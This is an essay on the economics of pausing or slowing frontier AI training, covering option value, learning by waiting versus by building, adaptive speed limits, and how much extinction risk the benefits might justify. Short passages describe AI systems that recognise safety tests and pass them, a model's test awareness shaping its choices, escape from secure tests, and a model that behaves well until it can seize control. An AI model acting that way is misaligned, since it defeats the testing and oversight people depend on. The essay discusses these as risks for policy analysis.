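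The information must also be able to change the decision. Waiting for the previous section's invented test, which 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones fail, would be worth 62 here. But if dangerous systems recognise the test and only 15 percent of them fail it, a failure raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to just over 14. Scaling is worth exactly zero at that probability, so the developer loses nothing by ignoring a failure, and a pass would not change the decision either. Waiting is then worth 27, the same as with no test.

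Somebody then has to act on the result. AISI did so when it paused its riskiest hacking tests. A company that has spent heavily on a model may find reasons to dismiss a failed test, especially if it never said beforehand how it would respond. If there is a one in three chance that the half-effective test will be ready, and a one in three chance that the company would act on the result, the chance of both is one in nine, and waiting only breaks even. An adaptive policy can make the company more likely to act, provided the company keeps to it.

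Holding back is worthwhile only if the loss from delay stays small enough, and that loss grows each time the test is postponed. Suppose each further period shrinks the payoffs by another 10 percent. Waiting six periods for the half-effective test is still slightly better than scaling at the start, but waiting seven is worse. A developer who expects the test next period can argue for waiting one more period every time it is postponed. Because lost periods can't be recovered, that argument may be sound each time and still lead to a worse result than scaling at the start.

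Delay can also be worthwhile even if nobody learns more about the original risk. According to a forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide with better information later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Safety research may improve both the information and the action. If researchers used the wait to make half of all dangerous systems safe, without being able to tell which ones, the probability of danger would fall to 5 percent and waiting would be worth 58.5. That is more than the 54 from a test that catches half of the dangerous systems, because a repaired system can still be used.

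All these calculations assume that the information comes with time. Some of it may come only from building larger systems, in which case waiting would postpone the learning as well.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

In the example, the developer can always scale later, but real delays may be hard to undo. Heyes and Kapur point out that an organisation can carry out only so many projects at once, so it may never return to one it postponed, even after learning that the project was good, or may return only by delaying something else. If there were a 44 percent chance that a pause would become permanent, waiting for the half-effective test would be worth no more than scaling now.

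The example also treats waiting as safe, leaving out the state hazard of existing models and the danger from less careful developers. Waiting would lose its advantage if it carried a chance of just under 4 percent of a loss of 600 that scaling now would have avoided.

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. Environmental damage may be permanent, and a cost-benefit analysis that overlooks this is biased against protective policies. But protection also has sunk costs, such as money spent on pollution filters that turn out to be unnecessary, and an analysis that overlooks those is biased in favour of acting now. Greater uncertainty, or an expectation of resolving it sooner, strengthens both the case for avoiding irreversible damage and the case for avoiding irreversible regulation.

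For frontier AI, holding back can cause losses that can't be recovered. A company that pauses while its rivals continue may never regain its lead, and the option it meant to preserve may then be worth much less. People may also die during the pause from a disease that a more capable model would have helped to cure. In the example, waiting for the half-effective test remains worthwhile until the separate loss from delay reaches 24. This threshold equals Dixit and Pindyck's option value, the most a developer should give up to be able to wait.

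Restrictions may also outlast their purpose. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, counts political inflexibility and sunk costs as an economic irreversibility, which is often larger than the irreversibility of the environmental damage. This is a serious objection to an open-ended ban on training, since the agency enforcing it may have little reason to declare the danger over. It is a weaker objection to a pause that ends on a set date unless the government renews it. A finding about pollution also doesn't carry over easily to extinction, because a society that has regulated too much can still change its laws.

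Many of the losses from waiting build up gradually, unlike those from a catastrophe. A one-month pause loses roughly a month of benefits, and the developer can limit the total by resuming. Losing a lead may be more sudden if a rival reaches some decisive capability first. The losses from waiting are therefore a stronger reason to avoid a long or indefinite pause than a short one that ends with a definite test.

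### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

In the example, better information can only strengthen the case for waiting, because a developer who has already scaled can't use it. But many real decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to do it, and in those cases the prospect of learning can weaken the case for holding back.

Suppose the residents of a town suspect that their well is contaminated. The harm would rise steeply with the total amount they drink, but giving up the well entirely would be very inconvenient. If nobody will ever test the water, they may decide to ration it for years. They have less reason to ration it this week if a laboratory will report results next week. If the test finds contamination, they can switch to another supply while their total dose is still small. Otherwise, this week's rationing would have been pointless.

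In 1980, Larry Epstein worked out a general condition for how the prospect of learning should affect what people do now. Doing slightly more today has a later benefit or harm that depends on what people come to believe. Better information leaves people surer of danger or surer of safety. If that lowers the later benefit on average, people should do less now, and if it raises the average, they should do more.

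Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither version of Epstein's condition, so his result can't show whether the prospect of learning justifies larger or smaller cuts in current emissions. When they added uncertainty and learning to an empirical climate model, the prospect of better information about the damage justified smaller cuts under most of the parameter values they tried, even though emissions in the model were irreversible.

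Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed that the answer depends on people's preferences. They modelled a society that consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods, with damage that depends on the accumulated amount. Researchers report on the toxicity between the periods. Society can then adjust its later consumption to the danger, so it expects to be better off and is more willing to consume now. But its later consumption also becomes more variable, because it depends on the findings, and cautious people prepare for that by consuming less now.

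In the model, better information leads to more caution now only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. *Risk aversion* measures how strongly people dislike uncertainty about what they will have, and *prudence* measures how much more they set aside when their future becomes more uncertain. For one standard family of preferences, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion, a common measure, is below 1. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of this measure run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not settle whether the condition holds.

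In their numerical example, with relative risk aversion at 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to below 2 if society also couldn't remove toxic material that had already built up. With risk aversion at 1, better information made no difference unless society faced that constraint. With risk aversion at 2, it raised early consumption without the constraint and could raise or lower it with the constraint.

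Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than its critics suggest. The two sides seem partly to be answering different questions, since Gollier and colleagues wanted a rule that holds for every improvement in information, and a particular improvement may favour caution even where no such rule exists. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Gollier and Treich accept that irreversibility can justify keeping options open, but think the general advice to do so whenever uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis".

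How far these exceptions apply to frontier AI depends on whether later caution can make up for earlier risk. It often can when, as with the town's well, the danger comes from prolonged use and people can still withdraw the model. A company expecting a good test in a month might then reasonably spend less on temporary precautions today. Later caution is no help if one training run produces a system that nobody can stop. Choosing whether to start such a run is much closer to Arrow and Fisher's all-or-nothing decision, so the prospect of a useful test is a reason to wait, provided the delay is tolerable and the developer would act on the result.

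## Does the evidence come from waiting or from building?

In the previous section's worked example, the safety test arrived after one period whether or not anyone scaled up the system. This is *learning by waiting*, in which evidence about a technology arrives as time passes. In *learning by doing*, evidence arrives only as people build or use the technology at larger scale. If researchers could develop the test only on a larger system, a developer would learn nothing by waiting and would do better to scale at once.

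Many arguments about pauses depend on whether people can learn about the dangers of AI by waiting or only by building larger systems. Those who expect to learn by waiting want to go slowly, while those who think it takes larger systems expect to learn very little from a full stop. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to address the risks properly is to "ship product and learn".

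### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new, faster-improving one, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, disaster strikes at a random date, and some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability. People learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

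Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. If a dangerous technology causes disasters at a rate of λ per year, t years without one multiply the odds of danger by e^(−λt). In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the probability of danger starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so 20 years without a disaster lower it to about 8 percent.

The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speeding up once people are fairly sure that it is safe. The illustration assumes damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50 percent chance that a sector can't switch back. If the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman chose these inputs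 as plausible examples. The starting probability, for instance, is twice the median answer about existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Damage grows with capability, so a disaster does more harm if the technology has improved faster. Delay also matters less, because more of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future and aren't lost by waiting a few years at the start. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first users adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but it then spreads much more slowly. This result requires the damage in a sector to exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

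Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so a sector that should wait longest might adopt first. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems if the government knew enough to set it. A single tax can't change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a temporary ban in the sectors with the largest potential for harm.

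The model is a limited guide to frontier training. In it, capability grows at a fixed rate whatever society does, so society chooses only how widely to use the technology. People in the model can also discover the dangers of a technology that nobody has adopted, which makes waiting unusually informative. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave learning from early adoption to later work.

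### When use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that society learns about a harm only by using AI. The more widely society uses AI in one period, the more likely it is to notice the harm before the next. The best rate of adoption then depends on whether society can withdraw a system that turns out to be harmful.

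Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use of a system brings benefits of 100 a period, and that there is a 28 percent chance that it also does damage of 400 a period. Payoffs in the second period count for 90 percent as much as those in the first. The average result is 100 − 0.28 × 400 = −12 a period, so a society that expected to learn nothing would reject the system. But if one period of full use reveals whether the system is harmful, and society can then withdraw it, adoption is worth

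−12 + 0.9 × 0.72 × 100 = 52.8.

If society can't withdraw the system, full use is worth −22.8. The best choice is then to start at about 42 percent of full use and expand if no harm appears, which is worth 2.6. With a 20 percent chance of harm, a society that expected to learn nothing would adopt the system fully at once. If it expected to learn more, it would start at about 69 percent, because it couldn't cut back later.

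The table gives Gans's general results for the first period, compared with a society that can't learn. Optimists would adopt without any prospect of learning, and pessimists would not.

| How society learns | If it can withdraw the system | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, no change for pessimists |

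Gans was writing mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. A society can suffer such harms and then change course. In the model, society learns of the danger from the damage, which doesn't help if the damage is a permanent loss of control. Learning by doing protects against catastrophe only if people get a survivable warning from smaller systems. In a later working paper, Gans finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, but this also assumes that someone survives to claim compensation and that the developer can pay it.

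A limited trial lets people learn from use while exposing few of them to harm. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer can release a system to a small group of users, and a larger group gives a better chance of learning something. When the risk is uncertain enough, the best policy is for the regulator to require such a trial, then either approve wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model.

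Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this policy to a tax because developers and regulators disagree about the risk. A tax on actual damage would not deter a developer who thinks a system is harmless, because that developer expects to pay nothing. A tax on expected damage would have to correct for the developer's private beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. In a 2023 version of the paper, the economists had concluded that neither approval nor testing was enough, and recommended combining testing with liability.

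Small trials can miss rare failures. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, while a trial of a million has about a 63 percent chance. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, testing also loses its value if the developer can't reverse a release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model after publishing its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Limits on release alone, including approval requirements, do not cover training or internal use.

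### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

Some evidence may require both more capable models and time to study them. Suppose, as another invented example, that warning signs first appear in models at capability level 50, that models can escape human control at level 60, and that researchers need three months to recognise the signs. A company that gains 3 levels a month will be at level 59 when the researchers raise the alarm, and can still stop, but one that gains 5 levels a month will already be at 65. A company that stopped at level 45 would not see the signs however long it waited.

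*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A firm chooses the scale of a technology, meaning how far to develop or deploy it, and can never reduce that scale. The firm and the regulator both learn as scale increases and as time passes, but the firm may learn more.

The proposed rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale at each date that depends on the regulator's information. The firm can scale as it likes below the cap without paying tax, but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. The regulator can raise the cap sooner after good news and stop raising it after bad news, but it can't lower the cap because the firm can't undo scaling it has already done. To set the caps, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it controlled it directly and had only its current information.

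The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm suffers less than society from harm, or gains more from success, and so is at least as willing to take risks as society is. They prove (Theorem 1) that the adaptive speed limit guarantees society a minimum outcome, whatever the firm might learn and however much risk it wants to take, and that no other system of taxes and limits guarantees a higher minimum.

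To see why, suppose the firm knows only what the regulator knows. No rule can then beat the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan achieves. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. A firm that always scales up to the cap is following the regulator's plan. A firm that stays below the cap must have private evidence of danger or expect useful evidence soon. If that is enough to hold back the firm, it would also hold back the regulator, which is more cautious. But a firm with good private evidence of safety still has to wait at the cap, because the regulator can't distinguish it from a reckless one.

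An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), models a technology that people learn about only by developing it. In that model, a fixed tax combined with a hard quota on development gives the best guarantee. Because the tax doesn't rise as the firm approaches the quota, a firm that learns of a danger still has a strong incentive to stop early.

A tax proportional to development, or no rule at all, could lead to unlimited losses. Suppose a firm will continue as long as it thinks the probability of danger is below 20 percent, while society would want to stop at anything above 5 percent. If the absence of disasters keeps the firm's estimate at 19 percent, the firm will keep developing the technology and the potential harm will keep growing. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism*. A hard quota stops such a firm, and if the regulator is learning too, the quota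 should change as the regulator's beliefs change. The 2026 rule adds a timetable to the quota. It needs no fixed tax, because the regulator in the later model doesn't value revenue.

### Would the regulator keep to the limit?

A firm may ignore a limit that it expects the regulator to abandon. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never has a reason to replace it later, whatever has happened. More exactly, no other rule for the remaining period would be at least as good in every case and better in some. A threat to permanently ban a company from training after a minor violation would probably fail this test, because the regulator would later want to relent, and the company would know this.

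Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 2 that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Any other rule with the same guarantee must set the same cap and must not penalise the firm for scaling up to it, so it can differ only by rewarding the firm for moving closer to the cap. Such a reward might lead a firm with private doubts to go ahead anyway, so the regulator would do better to cancel it, which leaves only the plain speed limit.

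The theorem applies to a regulator whose aims stay the same. It doesn't show that a new government would keep the limit, or that officials would resist company pressure to raise it.

The worst case in Theorem 1 covers anything the firm might know or want, but it takes the regulator's own beliefs as given. Both theorems would still hold if the regulator badly underestimated the danger and therefore set the cap too high. To find the right cap, the regulator would need to know how harm grows with scale and how quickly evidence will arrive, and nobody knows either for frontier AI. It would also have to measure scale and enforce the cap. In addition, the model has only one firm.

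In the model, the technology is either beneficial, so that more is always better, or harmful, so that more is always worse. But AI could be useful up to some level of capability and catastrophic beyond it. Experience below that level might then be little help in predicting what happens above it. The theorems as stated do not cover this case.

The assumption that scaling is irreversible is more accurate for the knowledge of how to build a model than for the model's use. A regulator can't make engineers forget what they know, but a company can withdraw a model and a government can restrict access to it, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. If people can undo some of the scaling, Gans's results suggest that more learning by doing is justified.

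Going slowly may also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as long as it is no more likely to become safe at larger scales. That condition would fail if safety researchers made faster progress with stronger models.

### Which dangers can each kind of learning reveal?

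Time alone can reveal a good deal about existing models. Researchers can look for flaws in a model long after its training ends, and criminals can discover new uses for it. Some effects on people take time to appear, however capable the model is. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that adopt language models and find only later that students learn less, when it may be impossible to stop using them. A pause in frontier training would give researchers time to study such effects before more capable models changed them.

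Other harms appear only when many people use a system. Gans points out that a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once it is widespread. Laboratory studies can find a system's direct effects, but they often miss what happens when people adapt to it and to each other. Companies could keep learning about these effects during a training pause by deploying the models they already have. A ban on release would prevent this learning, even if training continued.

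Researchers have to build larger or better-trained models to find out what such models can do. For example, awareness of being tested shaped the choices of Mythos 5.2 more often than those of earlier Claude models. Researchers could have extrapolated from the earlier models, but they needed the new one to check whether the trend continued. The same is true of a model's ability to automate AI research or break out of a secure test. A full stop would delay both the evidence about these dangers and the dangers themselves.

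This helps explain why some people who reject the 2023 letter support slowing down now. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. The second reason is better, since the lack of harm so far is weak evidence about stronger models. In 2023, researchers had no agents capable of the Hugging Face incident to study. Now they have such agents, so they would probably learn more from a pause today than they would have then, though they still couldn't find out how models much stronger than today's will behave.

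A model might also behave well until it was capable enough to take control, and only then act against its makers. Until then, each larger model would seem safe, and neither longer observation nor wider use would reveal the danger in time. Slowing down would help only if researchers used the time to find a way to detect the danger without relying on the model's behaviour, such as reliably reading its goals from its internal states.

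## How much risk would the benefits justify?

How fast to train depends on the risk of catastrophe, what people would gain from more capable models, what they would lose by getting them later, and how much they value those gains compared with survival. A company or government that knew the exact risk would still have to weigh the benefits. It would be absurd to accept a 5 percent chance of extinction for slightly better software, but perhaps tolerable to accept it to stop a plague that was about to kill everyone.

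The earlier example of a developer deciding whether to scale used an assumed gain of 100 and an assumed loss of 600. Some economists have tried to derive such numbers from how people trade money against the risk of death.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the long-run American rate. Each year it runs, it has a constant chance δ of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it, and afterwards keeps the level of consumption it has reached. The cumulative hazard is δT, so the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Jones tries 1 and 2 percent for δ and says he made both numbers up.

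The answer depends on v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 1% × 6 = 6 percent of consumption and adds 10 percent, so it is worthwhile. If δ is 2 percent, the cost is 12 percent and society should never switch the AI on. In general, it should run the AI until

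v = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate. With δ at 1 percent, that means running it until v has risen from 6 to 10. It rises because richer people have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

How much consumption has to grow before v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *log utility* (a relative risk aversion of 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Consumption has to grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If relative risk aversion is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If it is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent.

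The answers differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when relative risk aversion is above 1. When risk aversion is 2, Jones's formula for well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. Well-being is now 6 and cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth. Log utility has no ceiling, so enough wealth can justify almost any gamble.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption would still grow by 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk society should accept for different benefits.

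| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

An AI that cured diseases would justify far more risk than one that only made people rich, because extra years of life are not subject to the ceiling on well-being. In the last two columns, the AI cuts the ordinary death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so future life loses 2 percent of its weight each year without the AI and 1.5 percent with it. A steady stream of life is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years without the AI and 1/0.015 = 67 with it. People could therefore accept a 25 percent risk of extinction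 for longer lives alone.

Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk. At a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. If δ is 2 percent, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all, but the poorer person would want to run it for more than five years.

Jones prefers values of relative risk aversion above 1, as many economists do. One of his reasons is that at a value of 1 (log utility), society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, which he finds unappealing. This reason is an intuition about the result, not evidence about people's preferences. That evidence comes mostly from choices about ordinary incomes, savings and insurance, and nobody has observed how people choose when they could become 55 times richer.

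Jones points out that the model omits safety research, which might lower the risk during a delay and so be a reason to wait. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### What people would pay for safety

Jones later asked how much society should spend on making advanced AI safer if somebody is going to build it anyway. The answer in Jones (2025), *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, depends mainly on the *value of a statistical life*, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when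 they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States.

In the central case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Because these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which they varied, with the extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. These results do not count future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about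 0.3 percent.

In a third of the simulations, though, the best policy was to spend nothing. Some spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of output. In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if the extinction risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

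A serious danger justifies spending only if somebody knows how to reduce it. Because nobody knows how effective safety spending would be, Jones let ξ, which measures that effectiveness, range from 0 to 99 percent. His calculation also gives a rough test for slowing down, since lost growth is another way to pay for safety. A delay that cost 1 percent of GDP a year would be as good as spending that money on safety if it reduced the risk by as much.

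Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion about whether to build such systems at all. In the preferred case of *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner acting for humanity would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. This case assumes a relative risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year. The maximum acceptable risk rises to 45 percent with log utility (a relative risk aversion of 1) and falls to about 0.001 percent with a relative risk aversion of 2.

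Most of the gap between these limits and Jones's comes from the assumed value of life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. Well-being is then already so close to its maximum that growth can add almost nothing. In their preferred case, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing only this figure to Jones's 6 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The stricter limit therefore depends on a way of scaling well-being that is hard to reconcile with what people pay for safety.

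Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with log utility, a planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of each year's consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year and would return to its present level in about seven years. Their broader conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety doesn't depend on such figures, since Jones reaches it with an ordinary value of life.

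### Bostrom's 97 percent

People who are alive today will die anyway without some medical breakthrough. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what risk they should accept if superintelligence could prevent this. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

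(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Bostrom rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering risky surgery, and notes that about 170,000 people die every day.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. Doubt about the medicine makes less difference. With only a one in ten chance of reaching 1,400 years and otherwise no gain, the threshold would still be 77 percent, because the calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Few people seem to value their lives that way. Bostrom himself says few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

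Discounting future years by 3 percent a year, a rate Bostrom also uses, reduces the threshold from 97 percent to 44 percent. It also makes people's interests diverge, because on the same assumptions the threshold is about 76 percent for someone with ten years left to live and 34 percent for someone with sixty. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people would generally benefit from an earlier launch than young, comfortable people would.

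The 97 percent figure also compares launching now with never launching. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today, and a year of safety research would lower it to 40 percent. Launching today gives a life expectancy of 0.5 × 1,400, or 700 years. About 2.5 percent of people would die during a year's wait, but waiting gives 0.975 × 0.6 × 1,400, or about 820 years. Launching today is therefore the worse choice, even though its risk is far below the 97 percent threshold. Bostrom's timing models allow for such delays, and many favour a short pause. He also accepts that effective anti-ageing medicine from another source would be a reason to wait longer.

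The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that someone offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone would think the offer was mad.

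Bostrom replied to similar objections in the comments on a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that working out the consequences of a choice is useful whoever makes it, just as a patient can use a risk analysis before deciding on surgery. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a failed launch, unlike failed surgery, would also kill everyone who had refused the risk. Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't entitle a company to launch, even if the company has estimated the risk correctly.

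Another commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. This is partly right. Under Bostrom's rule, they should have refused a gamble with less than about a 3 percent chance of success but accepted one with a 5 percent chance, and nobody alive now would exist if that gamble had failed.

Bostrom says he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. He sees the interests of existing people as one part of a more complicated moral view, and he leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. He also says in the paper that its results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate, because policymakers and company heads may act on the conclusion and ignore the qualifications.

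### Counting future generations

Giving weight to future people can reverse Bostrom's result. Suppose that, without superintelligence, humanity would continue at its present size for another 10,000 years. Suppose also that a launch affects later generations only by determining whether they exist. There are then about 10,000 future years of life for each person alive today, and launching is better only if

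(1 − x) × (1,400 + 10,000) > 40 + 10,000.

The threshold falls from 97 percent to 12. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it falls to 0.14 percent.

A high discount rate removes most of this effect. At 3 percent a year, welfare more than 196 years from now makes up only 0.28 percent of the total. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, the planner would therefore accept an AI that was certain to cause human extinction, provided the extinction was at least 196 years away. With no discounting, the planner would refuse extinction at any date. Discounting future welfare this heavily is a moral choice about our descendants, and better forecasts of AI can't settle whether it is right.

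Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also helps people live longer. Jones tried a much lower discount rate in the case of unlimited consumption and a relative risk aversion of 2. This reduced the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI had no effect on the death rate, but raised it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halved the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. In a simpler example with no discounting, an AI that doubled everyone's lifespan would double the number of people alive at any time. Someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that.

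These results assume that people who turn down the AI now will never get its benefits. If humanity could reach the same medicine 50 years later by a safer route, nearly all future generations would still have it, and most of the harm from waiting would fall on the people who died during those 50 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for someone who counts future people equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. So the case for accepting a large risk for the sake of future generations is weak unless delay would permanently deprive them of the benefits or itself threaten their existence.

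### Could faster growth be safer?

In Jones's models, a society without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this overlooks the risky technologies that already exist. If staying at the present level of technology keeps people in danger, faster progress can get them out of danger sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard of extinction starts at 0.1 percent a year and that technical progress halves it every 50 years. The cumulative hazard over all future time is 0.001 × 50/ln 2, or 0.072, which gives a 7 percent chance of extinction. If all progress were twice as fast, the hazard would halve every 25 years and the chance of extinction would be about 3.5 percent.

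Growth may also make people more willing to pay for safety because, as in Jones's models, richer people value extra consumption less and survival more. Danger may then rise while a society develops new technology and fall once it is rich enough to protect itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk.

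This is a good argument against assuming stagnation is safe, but it supports faster frontier training only under several conditions. In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply it to a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies advance faster together, but frontier training mainly speeds up one. If AI capability advanced twice as fast but the methods for controlling it did not, society would reach dangerous models sooner without being any better prepared.

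The danger must also be mostly state hazard, which depends on the time spent at each level of technology. In the example above, rushed testing would cancel the whole benefit if it added more than 0.036 to the step hazard.

Society must also spend its new wealth on safety. In one version of the model, the hazard rises with consumption, and humanity can survive indefinitely only if the share of output it devotes to safety approaches 100 percent fast enough. Wealth alone may not make countries that cautious. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered.

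## When should a pause start, and how long should it last?

A society that expects to build superintelligence eventually still has to choose when to launch it. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, launching now is riskier than launching later. But some people will die of ordinary causes during the wait, before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when the added safety from waiting a little longer would only just make up for those deaths.

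### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's simplest timing model measures the benefits and harms of delay in years of life. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ before the AI is launched and at a much lower rate of m₁ after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone. The probability of failure, p, starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt).

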